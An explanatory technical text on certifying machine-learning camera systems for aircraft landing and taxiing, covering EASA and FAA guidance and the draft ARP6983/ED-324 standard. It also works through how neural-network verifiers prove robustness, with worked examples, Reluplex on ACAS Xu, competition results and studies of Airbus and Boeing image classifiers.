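The W-shaped process makes the data traceable, but an inspector can follow an image from the camera to the test report without learning which of its features the network relied on. A systematic search for gaps in the data, or an unusual test image, might expose an error like the one Daedalean's detector made with the traffic cone, but completing the steps does not guarantee that such an error will be found.

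### AI levels and design assurance levels

EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. The landing examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications.

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Possible landing function |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The pilot decides and acts, using the system's information | A display outlines the runway |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The pilot decides and acts, with help in choosing | The system suggests breaking off the approach |
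| 2A: cooperation | The system can act under the pilot's direction and oversight | The autopilot follows camera guidance while the pilot supervises |
| 2B: collaboration | The pilot gives up part of the authority but can still override the system | The pilot and the system share and reassign tasks during the approach |
| 3A: advanced automation with safeguards | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | A pilot on the ground watches the landing |
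| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts with no one supervising | The aircraft lands by itself |

At Levels 1 and 2, the user remains accountable for the operation. EASA expects its existing certification rules to work for Levels 1A, 1B and 2A if new means of compliance support them. Level 2B will need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3.

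An AI level is separate from a design assurance level (DAL), which depends on the harm a failure could cause. An autopilot that steers by camera while a pilot supervises could be Level 2A and still need a high DAL, because the pilot may have only seconds to correct an error just above the runway.

EASA sets its limits by DAL. For supervised learning, which uses labelled images, it will initially accept no learned item at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is DAL D. The agency's reasons are that it has little operational experience with the guidance and that there is not yet a way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

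### From concept papers to European rules

EASA began turning its guidance into regulation in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The framework would first support the aviation domains that the Act identifies and could later extend to others.

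The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual aviation domains. An applicant working on a landing camera therefore has a good idea of the likely rules but can't yet demonstrate compliance with a final version.

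In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the technical guidance to Level 3. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and describes this as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. An aircraft with nobody on board would need Level 3, but the authority discussed in Issue 03 goes well beyond that of the systems covered by the NPA.

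### The draft industry standard

The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that published the 2021 gap analysis has been writing a standard to fill those gaps. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an August 2025 FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft.

The draft's unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The new process takes over from conventional system development at the constituent. In a landing system, for example, the runway detector, the corner-marking network and the software that crops the image between them could form one constituent. The solver that calculates the pose from the corners is ordinary mathematics, so it could remain outside the constituent, under DO-178C. A constituent can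 contain several software and hardware items or be part of a single item, as when a small network sits inside a larger program.

The existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware still apply. The applicant assesses failures as usual, and their severity determines which objectives apply. The committee takes a performance-based approach, in which system-level requirements set thresholds for the model's performance and limits on its errors. Once in service, the model counts as software that either qualifies or does not.

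The first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to DAL C. It excludes information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying. The committee says it set these limits partly because the technology is new. A second issue would add further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had to address all of them, but the total is a poor measure of disagreement because ballot comments can range from typos to basic objections. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

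ED-324 missed that publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* lists it among the standards still in development and calls it the first international standard of its kind. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the committee's European half, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The exact day may mean little, because EUROCAE may simply enter the end of the planned year. The same page dates the gap analysis to 31 December 2020, whereas the committee's presentation gives 30 April 2021. The target for supporting information and worked use cases is June 2027, so applicants may have to use the standard for some months without them.

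### What a DAL C ceiling means for automatic landing

If an airliner's autopilot followed a camera all the way to touchdown, wrong guidance without a warning could fly the aircraft into the ground. That failure would be catastrophic and require DAL A. If a supervising pilot could usually prevent the crash, the safety assessment might rate the failure as hazardous, but that would still require DAL B, and both levels are above the ceiling.

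ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, can allow a lower assurance level for an item if an independent item would also have to fail before an accident could occur. For example, a learned detector at DAL C might work alongside a conventional channel at DAL A. The draft industry standard applies its limit to the item's level, so it could allow this design. EASA currently does not allow it, because its concept paper rules out any reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine learning constituent. The agency says it will revisit this limit as experience grows.

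For now, a developer has to use the camera only where its failure would be classified as no worse than major. The camera could show the pilot where the runway is, or warn that its image disagrees with the radio guidance. It could also guide the aircraft down to a height where the pilot must see the runway and take over, if the safety assessment supports a lower severity for that part of the approach. These uses would be worth having and would let the developer collect data in service, but they would not replace ILS in fog or let an airliner land without a pilot.

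The ceiling may matter less for the smallest aeroplanes. FAA guidance for light aircraft with a single piston engine has assigned DAL C even to catastrophic failures, because expensive safety requirements can keep useful equipment out of cheap aircraft. A camera-based landing aid could therefore reach a light aeroplane well before an airliner. In Europe, it would still have to meet EASA's other conditions, including the requirement for learning assurance evidence.

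Even with the ceiling, the standard would be a step forward, because developers would have a recognised process for level C if the authorities accept it as a means of compliance. The route that Dmitriev and colleagues found through DO-178C does not reach that level.

### The FAA's position

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses. It differs from EASA's approach mainly in being less detailed. The roadmap sets out principles and work for the FAA to do, whereas EASA's concept papers list objectives that an applicant can work through one at a time.

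A joint standard could bring the two systems closer together, as DO-178C did for conventional software. In June 2026 the agencies agreed to harmonise their approval pathways for advanced aviation technology and introduce automated flight decks faster. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that senior managers from both will regularly review progress. The commitments he lists are general and include no criteria for approving a neural network.

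### Whether any camera system has been approved

No authority appears to have publicly announced certifying a camera-based system that relies on a trained network. The closest candidate is an AI-based traffic detection system. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify it early in 2026 and would support it with continuous safety assessment in service. CAPA does not name the product. Daedalean makes one of this type, but other applicants might too.

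There is no clear public record of whether that approval went ahead, and the lack of an announcement does not show that EASA refused it. The conditions of any approval would be informative because Cima and colleagues rated such a detector's unannounced failure as hazardous, which would normally mean DAL B. The applicant would have had to justify a lower severity for its particular product or persuade EASA to make an exception to its own limit.

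## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A verifier's query consists of the trained network N, a set P of inputs, and a set Q of outputs that must not occur. The question is:

Is there an input x in P for which N(x) is in Q?

The verifier reports a query as "unsatisfiable" if no input in P produces an output in Q. Because Q contains the unwanted outputs, this result means that the property holds for every input in P. If some input in P does produce an output in Q, the query is "satisfiable", and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A timeout leaves the question open. Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds, a little over six hours, for each query about the Airbus object classifier and recorded those that ran out of time as unknown.

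Most queries about image networks concern local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays acceptable for every input within a stated change around one given image. For a classifier, an image x₀ and a permitted change of ε per pixel, the two sets are:

P = all images x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Q = all outputs in which some other class scores at least as high as the class the network gave x₀

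For the Airbus classifier, the verifier has to rule out the other three classes. For a network that outputs a measurement, such as distance from the centreline, the verifier might have to rule out every value more than half a metre from the original output.

A network can be locally robust and still wrong, for example if it mistakes a vehicle for a person in one image and in every similar image. Elboher and colleagues therefore ran their queries only on images the classifier had labelled correctly.

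A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods work. It has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the output must never exceed 0.6. P is the interval [−1, 1], and Q is every number above 0.6. A tester who tried −1, 0 and 1 would get an output of zero each time and learn nothing about the inputs in between.

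### Interval bounds

The cheapest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The second ReLU receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so it outputs something between 0 and 0.5. The output f is largest when the first unit is at the top of its range and the second at the bottom:

f ≤ 1 − 2 · 0 = 1

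This is true, but it doesn't prove that f stays below 0.6. It also isn't a counterexample, because no x produces that combination. The first unit reaches 1 only when x = 1, and then the second unit is at 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as though each had its own x. In a deep network, the resulting bounds get looser with each layer, and the bounds on the output may be too wide to prove anything.

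The advantage is speed. Computing the ranges takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that a network consists of linear formulas apart from its activation functions, and that standard linear programming solvers handle these formulas easily. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The second method puts the whole network in this form by replacing each ReLU with a few linear inequalities that the ReLU always satisfies.

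Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose interval bounds have shown that z lies between l and u. If l is positive, the unit is always on and y = z. If u is negative, it is always off and y = 0. Only when l is negative and u positive is the unit undecided, and then three inequalities enclose it:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of y against z, the relaxation's constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The real ReLU follows the two lower edges, but the relaxation allows every point in the triangle.

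Both units in the example are undecided. For the first, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output y₁ is at most (x + 1)/2. Because f subtracts the second unit's output y₂, the relevant constraints on y₂ are the lower edges, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Under these constraints, the largest value of y₁ − 2y₂ is 0.75, which occurs at x = 0.5, where y₁ can be 0.75 and y₂ can be 0. This is tighter than the previous bound of 1 because both units now share the same x.

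It is still above 0.6. The real network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the point the linear program found isn't a counterexample either. A verifier that stopped here couldn't give an answer. Such a verifier is incomplete, whereas a complete one decides every query if it has enough time.

Solving linear programs for every unit of a large network is slow, so the fastest tools use a shortcut called linear bound propagation. They keep only one line below each undecided ReLU, y ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the example, this gives a formula that depends only on x:

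f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the bound over the whole interval is 1, no better than before. With α = 1, it is 3. But at α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere, the same as the linear program's. The choice of slopes therefore matters, and a computer can search for good ones by adjusting them step by step. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Two other verifiers, CORA and PyRAT, pass geometric shapes called zonotopes through the layers. Zonotopes also preserve some of the connections between units that plain intervals lose.

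### Exact encodings

To remove the slack completely, a verifier can add a switch b to each undecided ReLU, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · b, y ≤ z − l · (1 − b), with b = 0 or 1

The inequalities force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. A problem with both binary and continuous variables is a mixed-integer program, and commercial solvers exist for it. If b may also take fractional values between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the triangle from the previous method, so the only difference between the two methods is that this one requires b to be 0 or 1.

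Another exact approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of solvers that combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. The engineer writes each ReLU as "if z is at least 0 then y = z, otherwise y = 0", and the solver works through the combinations. For the example there are four:

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output f | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
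| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The last combination is impossible, since x can't be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. But n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that solvers that enumerate them are practical only for very small networks.

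### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. In the example, the linear relaxation gave 0.75, so the verifier picks an undecided unit, say the first, and splits the query into one where x is at most 0 and one where x is at least 0.

In the first half, both units are off, so f = 0 and that branch is finished. In the second half, the first unit is on and y₁ = x exactly. The second unit is still undecided, but its lower edges are enough:

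f ≤ x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

This bound is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The network outputs 0.5 there, so the bound is exact. The output stays below 0.6 in both branches, so the verifier completes the proof after one split, without splitting on the second unit.

Looser bounds require more splits. With interval bounds alone, a verifier can also reach a proof by repeatedly halving the input range, but it needs six pieces instead of two. Much of verifier design involves balancing the time spent computing each bound against the number of branches.

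Here, splitting on the first unit is equivalent to splitting the range of x, but in larger networks the two differ. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones. Splitting inputs is infeasible for an image, because halving the range of each of 1,024 pixels just once would create about 10³⁰⁸ boxes.

A verifier can look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. The tool NNV, for instance, first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If one of them violates the property, the property is disproved and the query ends.

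### Why no method is fast on every query

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding these queries is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all of them in time that grows only moderately with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

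1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Since a network's inputs can be fractions, the construction also has to force each letter to be near 0 or 1. The expression in Katz and colleagues' paper also allows 0.5. To fix this, the query can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, where x is the letter's value. Between 0 and 1, this holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

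NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real queries are much easier. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 letters each, and three of the seven verifiers solved all of them. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. This pattern is common because a verifier can settle a satisfiable query with one lucky guess but has to cover every branch to complete a proof.

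In practice, the running time depends mostly on how many ReLUs remain undecided. Units that are always on or always off add no branches, and each split can settle others further along. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest.

More inputs leave more units undecided. In the earlier example of an adversarial input, changing 1,024 pixels by 0.01 each moved a unit's sum by about 1. With only five inputs, the same change to each would move the sum by 0.005, so the unit would be far less likely to switch on or off.

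The width of P affects proof time for the same reason. For one test point, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01. The proof took 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1.

The shape of P also affects whether a verifier can prove robustness. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) considers camera movement, which shifts many pixels in a coordinated way. If a set lets every pixel vary independently and is wide enough to include the shifted images, it also includes a great many images that no camera movement would produce. The bounds then become too loose to prove robustness, even if the network handles every real movement correctly.

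### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The study by Katz and colleagues at Stanford University also introduced this kind of verification to aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft comes close. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

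Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has 300 ReLUs and outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Two other quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height, determine which of the 45 networks to use.

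Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because faulty advice could still occur between the tested points. They wrote a verifier called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one by one, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after correcting that unit five times.

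The team that built Reluplex first compared it with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, solved three, and the best two of the four SMT solvers solved two each.

The Reluplex paper checks ten properties of the advice given by collision-avoidance networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying fast. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied.

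The ten properties required 171 queries. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. The queries it finished took about ten days of computing in total.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team later decided that this rating was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice, so the fault lay in the property. The remaining counterexample confirmed an inconsistency between one network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

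This was much easier than verifying an image network would have been, because the network had only five numerical inputs. With so few, the bounds stay fairly tight and the verifier can also divide up the input space. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that fixed the two speeds and cut the remaining space into 304,000 boxes. The study first ran a fast, incomplete verifier on every box, then used Reluplex and another exact solver on those still undecided. Wherever the network's advice remained unproved, the system would use a stored table entry.

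The inputs also have physical meanings, so an engineer can describe "an aircraft directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed. A proof then covers every encounter within those ranges. Images of a runway can't be described this way, so proofs about image networks usually start from one photograph and cover only images that differ slightly from it, which is a far weaker result.

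### What verifiers could handle in 2025

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides the best public evidence of what these methods can verify. Every year, its organisers run the entrants' tools on the same sets of queries, using cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The figures below come from the 2025 edition, so newer tools may do somewhat better.

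Progress since Reluplex is clear on the ACAS Xu networks, which are still one of the benchmarks. Three tools each solved all 186 queries in the 2025 set within the limit of 116 seconds per query, one of them without a graphics processor. Each tool therefore needed at most six hours for the whole set.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, did on benchmarks with different kinds of input.

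| Benchmark | Numbers in the input | Weights and biases | Queries answered | Proofs / counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 100% | 139 / 47 |
| cGAN: distance to a vehicle in generated images | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 100% | 9 / 12 |
| Collins RUL: remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 100% | 39 / 23 |
| MetaRoom: indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99% | 94 / 5 |
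| CORA: digits and small photographs | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 85% | 22 / 131 |
| CIFAR-100: small photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 100 / 29 |

The cGAN networks have up to 68 million weights and biases, yet the tool resolved every query. Each network internally generates an image from five numbers and then estimates a distance from that image, so P has only five dimensions. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller but have 3,072 inputs, and more than a third of their queries were still unresolved after 100 seconds.

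The percentages count answered queries, and an answer can be a counterexample instead of a proof. In the CORA benchmark, most were counterexamples. The 99% for MetaRoom is less encouraging for aircraft cameras than it looks, because the queries involve tiny movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft's vibration would move a camera far more than that.

The CIFAR-100 figure may be too pessimistic, because the team that proposed the benchmark left out every image that a simple version of its own method could already verify. The remaining queries are therefore unusually hard. But the team also used that method to train the networks, which tends to make them easier to verify than ordinary ones.

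On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV's entry included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. NNV still placed first on this benchmark in the competition's main ranking, without a penalty.

That ranking depended on how the organisers checked counterexamples. They ran each one through the network again and accepted it only if the output violated the property exactly. Rounding differs slightly between processors, however, so a counterexample can be valid on one computer and narrowly fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore also published a second scoring, which tolerates a difference of one millionth:

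| Tool | Incorrect results, exact check | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs and its developer doesn't claim its results are proofs. The other tools had few recorded errors compared with the hundreds or thousands of queries each answered. But a tool with no recorded errors may still have made some, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

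### From benchmark images to a runway detector

In colour, an image from LARD 2.0's sample landing scenario contains about 3.1 million numbers, 1,024 times as many as a CIFAR-100 photograph.

The competition's closest equivalent to a runway detector is a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2. It takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the proposers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image.

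The 2025 edition included a full-size image classifier, VGGNet16, with 138 million weights and biases and about 150,000 input numbers. Some of its queries change only one pixel, while others change all of them. It was in a separate track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. Its inclusion is not evidence that any tool can verify it under realistic changes.

A detector can also be harder to verify than its number of weights suggests. Suppose its first layer slides 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels across such an image, 1,024 pixels wide and high, moving two pixels at a time. The layer has only 448 weights and biases, but it applies them at about 262,000 positions, which gives it about 4.2 million ReLUs. The whole Airbus object classifier has roughly 8,000. If even 1% of the ReLUs in that first layer were undecided, a verifier would have to handle 42,000 of them before reaching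 the second layer.

For now, complete verification of a full-size runway detector looks unrealistic unless P is very narrow. Developers can verify a smaller network, crop the image first, or accept an incomplete verifier that leaves more queries unresolved. They can also limit P to image changes described by a few numbers, such as a uniform change in brightness. This adds the same amount to every pixel, so P has one dimension whatever the image size, but the verifier still has to handle all the ReLUs.

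## Proving that a classifier tolerates noise, lighting changes and camera movement

Researchers have used verifiers to check how aircraft image classifiers respond to noise, lighting changes and camera movement. They proved that an Airbus classifier gives the same classification for most test images despite large changes in brightness. Most attempts to prove tolerance to noise and camera movement failed or ran out of time, and each proof covered changes to only one photograph.

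### Noise, brightness and contrast as formulas

Elboher and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on the Airbus object classifier, which sorts what a camera picks up near a taxiing aircraft into four classes. They defined three ways in which an original image x′ could change into an image x, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white:

Noise: |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Brightness: xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b for every pixel i, with |b| ≤ β

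Contrast: xᵢ = μ + c · (x′ᵢ − μ) for every pixel i, with |c − 1| ≤ γ

The noise formula is the usual one for local robustness queries. An ε of 0.05 is about 13 of the camera's 256 shades of grey. A brightness change raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount b. A contrast change moves every pixel towards or away from an average grey μ, which was 0.2585 in these tests. Halving the contrast (c = 0.5) would turn a pixel value of 0.6 into 0.43 and 0.1 into 0.18.

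A standard robustness query gives each input its own range, but the brightness and contrast formulas make all the pixels change together. The team solved this by adding a layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer holds the fixed original pixel values and one extra node for b, which can vary between −β and β. The classifier receives each pixel's original value plus b. This produces an ordinary noise query in which only one input varies. If the original pixels may also vary by ε, the same construction covers noise and brightness together.

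For contrast, the new layer has a single node for c, and its connection to pixel i has the weight x′ᵢ − μ. Since the weights depend on the image, the team had to build a separate network for every photograph. Verifiers typically support only linear operations, so c and the pixel values can't both vary if the formula multiplies them. This rules out combining contrast and noise directly.

The brightness formula also ignores overexposure. A real sensor can't record anything brighter than white, so strong glare erases detail. In the formula, a pixel at 0.7 that brightens by 0.5 becomes 1.2, and all the differences between pixels stay the same. A proof for β = 0.5 therefore doesn't cover overexposure, which may be the hardest part of a lighting change for the classifier.

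### How the search avoids most queries

The team wanted results for five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5, or 30 combinations per image. Many of these results follow from others. A counterexample at noise 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.1, because the higher level allows every change to the image that the lower one does. For the same reason, a proof at 0.1 also holds at 0.05.

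The search starts at the highest noise level with no change in brightness. After a counterexample it lowers the noise by one step, and after a proof it raises the brightness by one step. Suppose the classifier tolerates any of the brightness changes on a certain image, but tolerates noise only up to 0.05 and only if the brightness changes by no more than 0.2. The search would then go as follows:

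1. Noise of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 without a brightness change each give a counterexample. Every combination with these noise levels must fail too.
2. Noise of 0.05 gives a proof, and so do the combinations of 0.05 with brightness changes of 0.1 and 0.2.
3. Noise of 0.05 with a brightness change of 0.3 gives a counterexample, so 0.4 and 0.5 must also fail at this noise level.
4. Only brightness changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 without noise remain. The search tries the middle one first. A proof at 0.4 covers 0.3, and one more query settles 0.5.

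In at least one case, nine queries settled all 30 combinations. On the real images, the search called the verifier 13,231 times, an average of about 12 calls per image, and deduced the other 59% of the results. Timeouts made it less efficient, because an unknown result can't be used to deduce results for other combinations. Contrast has only one parameter, so the team used a binary search over nine levels, which took 3,915 calls and avoided 62% of those needed to test every level.

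### What the Airbus classifier tolerated

The classifier labelled 1,145 test images correctly. The noise and brightness analysis timed out on 48 of them, leaving 1,097. The table gives the certified share, the percentage of these images for which the verifier proved local robustness.

| Noise ε | No brightness change | Brightness ±0.1 | Brightness ±0.3 | Brightness ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 97.8% | 92.3% | 87.3% |
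| 0.05 | 21.4% | 17.7% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The contrast results cover all 1,145 images. The verifier proved robustness for 96% of them at γ = 0.1, 73% at γ = 0.5 and 21% at γ = 0.9. Only five contrast results remained unknown.

Every query about brightness alone produced either a proof or a counterexample. Noise was different, as the counts for noise without a brightness change show:

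| Noise ε | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

At noise 0.05, the verifier could neither prove robustness nor find a counterexample for almost half of the images, so the classifier could be robust on anywhere from 21% to 70% of the full set. At 0.2, the verifier found a counterexample for 99%. Proofs also took longer as the noise grew, averaging 315 seconds at 0.05 and 1,887 seconds at 0.1. Proofs about brightness alone took between 70 and 84 seconds on average.

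Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and find this somewhat reassuring. Engineers can reduce some sensor noise by filtering images and knowing the camera well, but they can't control the weather or the time of day.

The comparison is uneven, however, because a brightness change has one free number and noise has 1,024. The noise set at 0.05 therefore contains every brightness change up to 0.05 and many other patterns. The counterexamples come from the worst of these patterns, which random sensor noise of the same strength is very unlikely to produce. A noise level of 0.05 is also high by research standards. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice by testing networks for small colour photographs at 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.008 and 0.03.

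The percentages also depend on which images are counted. Research on robust training usually reports certified accuracy, the share of the whole test set for which a verifier proves robustness. The Airbus test set has 1,342 images, including those the classifier got wrong. The team proved the classifier robust to brightness changes of 0.5 on 71% of all 1,342 images, and to noise of 0.05 on 17.5%.

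The proofs also assume that something else has already found the object. The team cropped the full video frame to a square of 224 by 224 pixels centred on the object, then shrank it to 32 by 32. On an aircraft, another function would have to do this, and the proofs don't cover off-centre crops.

### Noise on a larger image

The Airbus images are tiny. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) applies the verifier Venus to a larger network from Boeing. Boeing had trained the network to recognise vehicles and people, and to report anything else, such as another aircraft, as novel. The network has roughly 100,000 neurons and reads colour images of 255 by 255 pixels, each containing about 195,000 numbers. It was far from a finished product, with an overall error rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

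Venus turns a query into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a commercial solver. The original version ran out of memory or time when writing the program for this network, so the team changed the encoding to use the fact that each node in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the layer before it. They then picked 20 correctly classified images at random and allowed two hours per query.

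| Noise ε | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such work, neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. Both of the smaller noise levels are below that, so the original photograph is the only image in these sets that the camera could store. The 20 proofs in the first row are therefore almost no evidence of how the network would behave in flight. The third noise level, about two and a half shades, is the first that matters in practice, and the team proved nothing at that level. One of the ten counterexamples made the network report a vehicle as a novel object. The team notes that more computing time could settle the images that timed out.

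Verification is much easier without images, as the study's second network shows. This network predicts whether an aircraft landing at an airport without a control tower will collide with a vehicle on the ground. Its eight inputs are the position (two numbers), heading and speed of the aircraft and the vehicle, and it has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. If the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 0.75, the system breaks off the landing. Venus answered every query in less than a second.

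The team tested this network on 50 situations that led to a collision and 50 that did not. At the largest permitted change in the inputs, Venus proved that the answer stayed the same in all the safe situations and in 45 of the dangerous ones. The other five are not necessarily errors, because the changed inputs may describe a situation in which the vehicles would miss each other. In a separate test that varied one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed had the most influence. Changing it produced counterexamples in 3 of 50 situations, compared with 1 for each of the remaining inputs.

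Someone has to make the same judgement about images. No classifier should be expected to recognise a person in an image that is dark enough, so a counterexample that dark shows only that the permitted change was too large.

### From camera movement to pixel positions

Vibration, gusts and small differences in mounting change the camera's viewpoint. A noise set wide enough to include the resulting images is too wide for a useful proof. If the image shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking can go from nearly black to nearly white, so ε would have to be close to 1.

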